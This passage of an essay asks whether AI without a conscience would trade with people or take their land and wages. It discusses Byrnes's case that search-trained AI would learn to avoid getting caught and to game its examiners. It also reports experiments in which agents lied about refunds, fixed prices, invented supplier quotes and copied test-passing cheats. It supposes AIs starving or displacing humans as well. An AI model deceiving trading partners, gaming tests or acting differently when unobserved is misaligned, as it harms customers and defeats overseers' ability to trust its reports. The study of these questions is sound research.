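According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income, and sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If resources' share of income stayed at 5 percent and technology stood still, a thousandfold increase in machines and AI workers would cut wages by about 29 percent, and a millionfold increase would halve them. Wages would fall faster if resources became harder to replace and took a larger share of income.

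Barnett hopes that AIs and people will trade, but he is pessimistic about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, January 2025), he argues that better technology may keep wages up for many years, but not indefinitely. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more and more AIs will compete for the same land and energy.

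In an all-human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers starve and the shortage of labour pushes wages up again. An AI can keep working for the cost of its electricity, so wages could stay too low to feed a person. Barnett guesses the chance of this is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

The person in the example could therefore starve even if nobody robbed him. If he rented his land, he would have to outbid an AI willing to pay up to 20 parts an hour, while he could earn only 2. Comparative advantage guarantees that he has something to sell, but the price may be too low for him to live on.

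Forecasts for the next few years are much less extreme. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which the economy is 32 percent larger by 2030. In that scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) uses data from 12 industrialised countries and finds that wages can rise even as workers receive a smaller share of output.

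People may also keep doing physical work for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing power than mathematics. If computing power stays scarce enough, leaving such work to people is cheaper. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a strong reason to trade with them, but only until it could afford robots to do the work.

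People might also prolong this period by law. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people, such as restrictions on the land and energy data centres can use. In the example, a law that kept the AI off the person's land would make trade its best legal choice. But enforcing that law against a superintelligence might be impossible.

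### Human baristas and shareholders

Some work is valuable because a person does it. The economist Alex Imas calls this the "relational sector" in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas and his colleagues sold art prints, telling some buyers that a person had made them and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, buyers paid much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, they paid a lot less for the human print, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas takes this as evidence that people want a connection with the artist.

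*What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why work might remain for people: comparative advantage, a taste for human service, and tasks that people think a human ought to do for moral reasons. The last two give people reasons to hire each other, but an unaligned AI need not share them. Patel points out that only humans prefer to be served by humans, for example by a barista. An AI's factories can therefore supply each other without buying anything from people.

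Most people might not need wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also get income from investments and other sources. Trammell likewise guesses that most income will eventually come from investments or redistribution.

This would be a comfortable outcome, but it makes the argument about trade harder to defend. A worker gives an AI something in return for pay, while a shareholder who does no work receives an income because others respect his property. An AI that could safely take the shares would lose nothing by doing so, unless it needed the property system for its own protection, as Assadi hopes.

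### Weak groups and wild animals

Barnett thinks that people's weakness could also help protect them. In his debate with Byrnes, he accepted that AIs would find it easier to harm people once human work mattered less and people could no longer retaliate effectively. But he argued that AIs would also gain less by removing them. For example, hunter-gatherers almost never get in your way, so you can ignore them. If they controlled the world's major governments and you strongly disagreed with their policies, you might have reason to oppose them.

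This reply deals with one important motive for violence. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI attacks partly because humans might switch it off, and people who had lost all their power couldn't do that. But the AI might still want their land. In the example, the land is worth 20 parts an hour to the AI whether or not its owner is a threat. Many of the remaining hunter-gatherers live in deserts, rainforests or the Arctic, where farmers had little use for the land. Elsewhere, farmers and settlers drove many such groups out even though they posed no threat to anyone's government.

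An AI could also harm people without wanting to remove them or take anything from them. People kill wild animals when they clear forests and build roads, usually because protecting the animals would cost money. Barnett raises this objection himself and gives three reasons why people might fare better than animals: AIs may want the same protection for themselves once newer AIs overtake them, people can negotiate, plan and make agreements, and people might keep up by enhancing their own abilities or uploading their minds to computers.

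Enhancement might make people more useful, but an enhanced person would still have to produce more than an AI could with the same energy. Negotiation could help even people with no useful skills. As Grace points out, a creature that can understand a warning can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it.

Suppose the AI could keep the person alive in a compact indoor settlement by giving up 3 parts an hour. It would gain 17 parts an hour from his land if he agreed to move there, and 20 if it threw him out, before counting losses from the fight. It would prefer the deal only if it expected to lose more than the equivalent of 3 parts an hour to fighting and damage. In that case, both sides could do better than they would by fighting.

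But the person would be taking a serious risk. Once he moved, he would have nothing else the AI wanted, and the AI could save 3 parts an hour by no longer feeding him. Native Americans who gave up land in return for reservations and supplies faced a similar danger. In the winter of 1883–84, after the bison disappeared and government rations ran short, hundreds of Blackfeet starved to death in Montana.

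## How do today's AI agents behave when cheating pays?

No AI can yet drive people off their land, but AI agents can already lie to a supplier or withhold a customer's refund. Researchers have begun to measure when they do. The results bear directly on the argument from psychopathic people only if these agents have no conscience and cooperate for gain, which is doubtful for most of them.

### Imitators and ruthless planners

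Most of today's agents run on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes, who debated Barnett about norms, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) that this makes them mild. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical explanations for how a capable AI finds actions that work. It may copy what a skilled person would do, in which case it also picks up most people's reluctance to cheat. Or it may search for whatever achieves a goal, as systems do in reinforcement learning, where they try things out and repeat what earns a high score.

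Searches of this kind often find solutions that nobody wanted. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, a later Q&A, Byrnes retells the story of a student who evolved a program to play a form of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program requested moves so far away that its opponents crashed, so it won by default. Byrnes thinks the same process would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", which is the rule Hume's knave follows.

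Byrnes accepts part of the argument about trade. He expects AIs that don't care about people to act kindly at first, because kindness will be profitable, and to stop once they are numerous and capable enough to take everything. He says human brains, like these AIs, learn from rewards and plan ahead, but they also have unusual built-in rewards that make most people care about each other. Nobody knows how to write such rewards for a machine. On this account, psychopathic people are a rough model of the AIs he fears, while today's language models are more like other people.

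He doesn't expect the mildness to last. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will either add much more search to language models or replace them.

Several readers objected. Levoso pointed out that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of language models' training, and that a planner built on top of human imitation might keep human-like goals. Another reader thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a decent character by continuing to train for it as the AI learned. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed simulation and have to invent new sciences, as humanity did. They would need a standard for deciding which ideas to keep, and he thinks that standard would gradually replace what they had absorbed from human text.

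Nobody knows how quickly this would happen. A reader commenting on Byrnes's follow-up, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, noted that an agent's goals may take very little information to specify, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them and leave nearly all its knowledge intact. Byrnes largely agreed but said there is now some evidence from real models.

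Language models have also settled well-known mathematical problems, such as the unit distance conjecture, which seems to conflict with the claim that imitators can't get far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes answers that mathematicians could understand these results using concepts they already had, whereas people took 200 years to build whole fields such as modern number theory. The difference is real, but it is unclear how many new results would count against his view.

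One reader objected that an AI in training might score better by simply following the rules than by always looking for a chance to cheat, if it could rarely cheat unseen and the penalties were heavy. He said that he would lose his friends if he only pretended to care about them, and that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks a clever AI would work out what its examiners were looking for and supply it. If so, good behaviour in an experiment would be hard to interpret.

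### Repeated games and haggling

Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and other models play simple games for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected even once. The repeated-game threshold assumes this harsh punishment. Both players could see every defection, they kept meeting, and neither was weaker.

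A selfish player who knew that the tenth round was the last would have defected from the start, so the result is not clear evidence of shrewd self-interest, though it looks like it. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including this strategy, and the model may have been repeating it. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger and weaker language models as buyers and sellers haggling over consumer goods. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. An agent that drives a hard bargain is still trading, since the other side can refuse. The experiment suggests that people with weaker agents would get worse terms, but it doesn't show whether a stronger agent would rob them if it could.

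### A year of selling snacks

A test by the company Andon Labs, described in its *Vending-Bench 2*, gives agents more room to misbehave. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. According to Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the instructions were to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

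Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have taken this literally. Inc. reports that the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against paying it, and that Andon Labs found it lying to customers about refunds. In the competitive version, according to Futurism, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

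Its successors' behaviour has not steadily improved or worsened. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other tricks. It also earned less, but this may be because it was less able rather than because it was more honest. It also did badly on the company's floor-plan drawing test, where there is nobody to cheat.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices.

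TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a later model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three more, and each of the three ran the business six times on its own.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals, ignored complaints that called for refunds |
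| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

The last three did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. The balances don't show whether the deception made money, because the most and the least successful models both deceived suppliers. To find out, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without the option of lying.

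The agents dealt with suppliers repeatedly, so they had relationships to lose. But a supplier can't easily check a quote that an agent claims to have from another supplier, and no overseer stepped in. The agents' own customers were the weakest party, since someone who is owed $3.50 can do little except complain. The agents behaved much like Hume's sensible knave. The simulation gave them no way to seize a supplier's warehouse, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred that to trading.

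It is also unclear whether the agents thought they were wronging anybody. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Lying to a supplier who doesn't exist is a bit like bluffing at poker, especially when the agent has been told to do whatever it takes. This excuse is weaker for Fable 5, which, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under another name. In one run it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

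### How cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which accepted only a wrong answer, so all correct code failed it. The agent could submit honest code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it accepted. The instructions always forbade such cheating.

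Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. The closest thing to a test of deterrence was a line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalised. That line reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent.

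Incentives mattered. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message. But an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy code that a reviewer had just rejected. Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the record, which showed them how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

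The agents also responded to warnings that carried no threat. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, the number who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. This looks more like conformity than amoral calculation.

Vaid then placed one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Successful cheating spread by imitation, as Barnett would predict. The results also offer some support for Byrnes's view that order depends on the majority. A quarter of the agents in each network were honest by design. Three rounds after the cheat appeared, 30 percent of the other agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent,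 compared with 12 percent if the honest agents posted warnings.

The 20,111 agents in the study were sessions of a handful of models, and about 16,000 of them used the same one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The study is therefore more like testing one person thousands of times than surveying a population. Anyone who read the code could also see the cheats. No trading partner lost anything or could walk away, and the agents had no power over a weaker party, so the results are more about breaking rules than preying on others.

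One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never used it, reporting the faulty test every time. But the same model was less honest in the vending test, where it invented price histories for its suppliers. This may be because Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade the cheat, whereas the vending test asked for as much money as possible. Opus 5.5 might also have recognised Vaid's problems, which came from a published benchmark.

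### Telling calculation from conscience

An agent may keep a bargain in an experiment because it has worked out that honesty is to its advantage. It may also do so because its training gave it something like a conscience, or because it suspects a test and behaves as its developers would like. Only the first explanation would support the argument that an AI without conscience would trade with people.

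An experiment could separate them by varying the chance of exposure and the agent's beliefs independently. The patient merchant without a conscience cheats only when his chance of exposure is below about 19 percent, so researchers could have an agent sell goods to a buyer who tracks either one parcel in four or one in ten, and tell the agent which. In some runs, they would also give the agent good reason to think that the buyer was real and that nobody was testing it.

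| What keeps the agent honest | One parcel in four tracked, agent suspects a test | One in ten tracked, agent suspects a test | One in ten tracked, agent suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation that trade pays | Honest | Cheats | Cheats |
| Trained values | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Wish to pass the test | Honest | Honest | Cheats |

The last column is the hardest to arrange. Byrnes expects a smart AI to tell experiments from real life, and he is more likely to be right about more capable models. Testing agents on real sales would help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. But the company monitors those machines for misbehaviour, and an agent might guess that it is being monitored.

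Researchers could also look inside the model for the suspicion that it is being tested. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when a small open model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for having explicit permission to cheat, agents that saw a cheat accepted scored 0.49. A similar probe for the belief "this is a test" might show which runs belong in the last column, if it worked on much larger models.

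A more direct test would use an AI that had never learned from human text. Byrnes writes that he would definitely be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random settings, turned out not to be psychopathic. Such a model would have no human decency to imitate. If the argument about trade is right, it would keep its bargains when the buyer tracked one parcel in four and break them when the buyer tracked one in ten.
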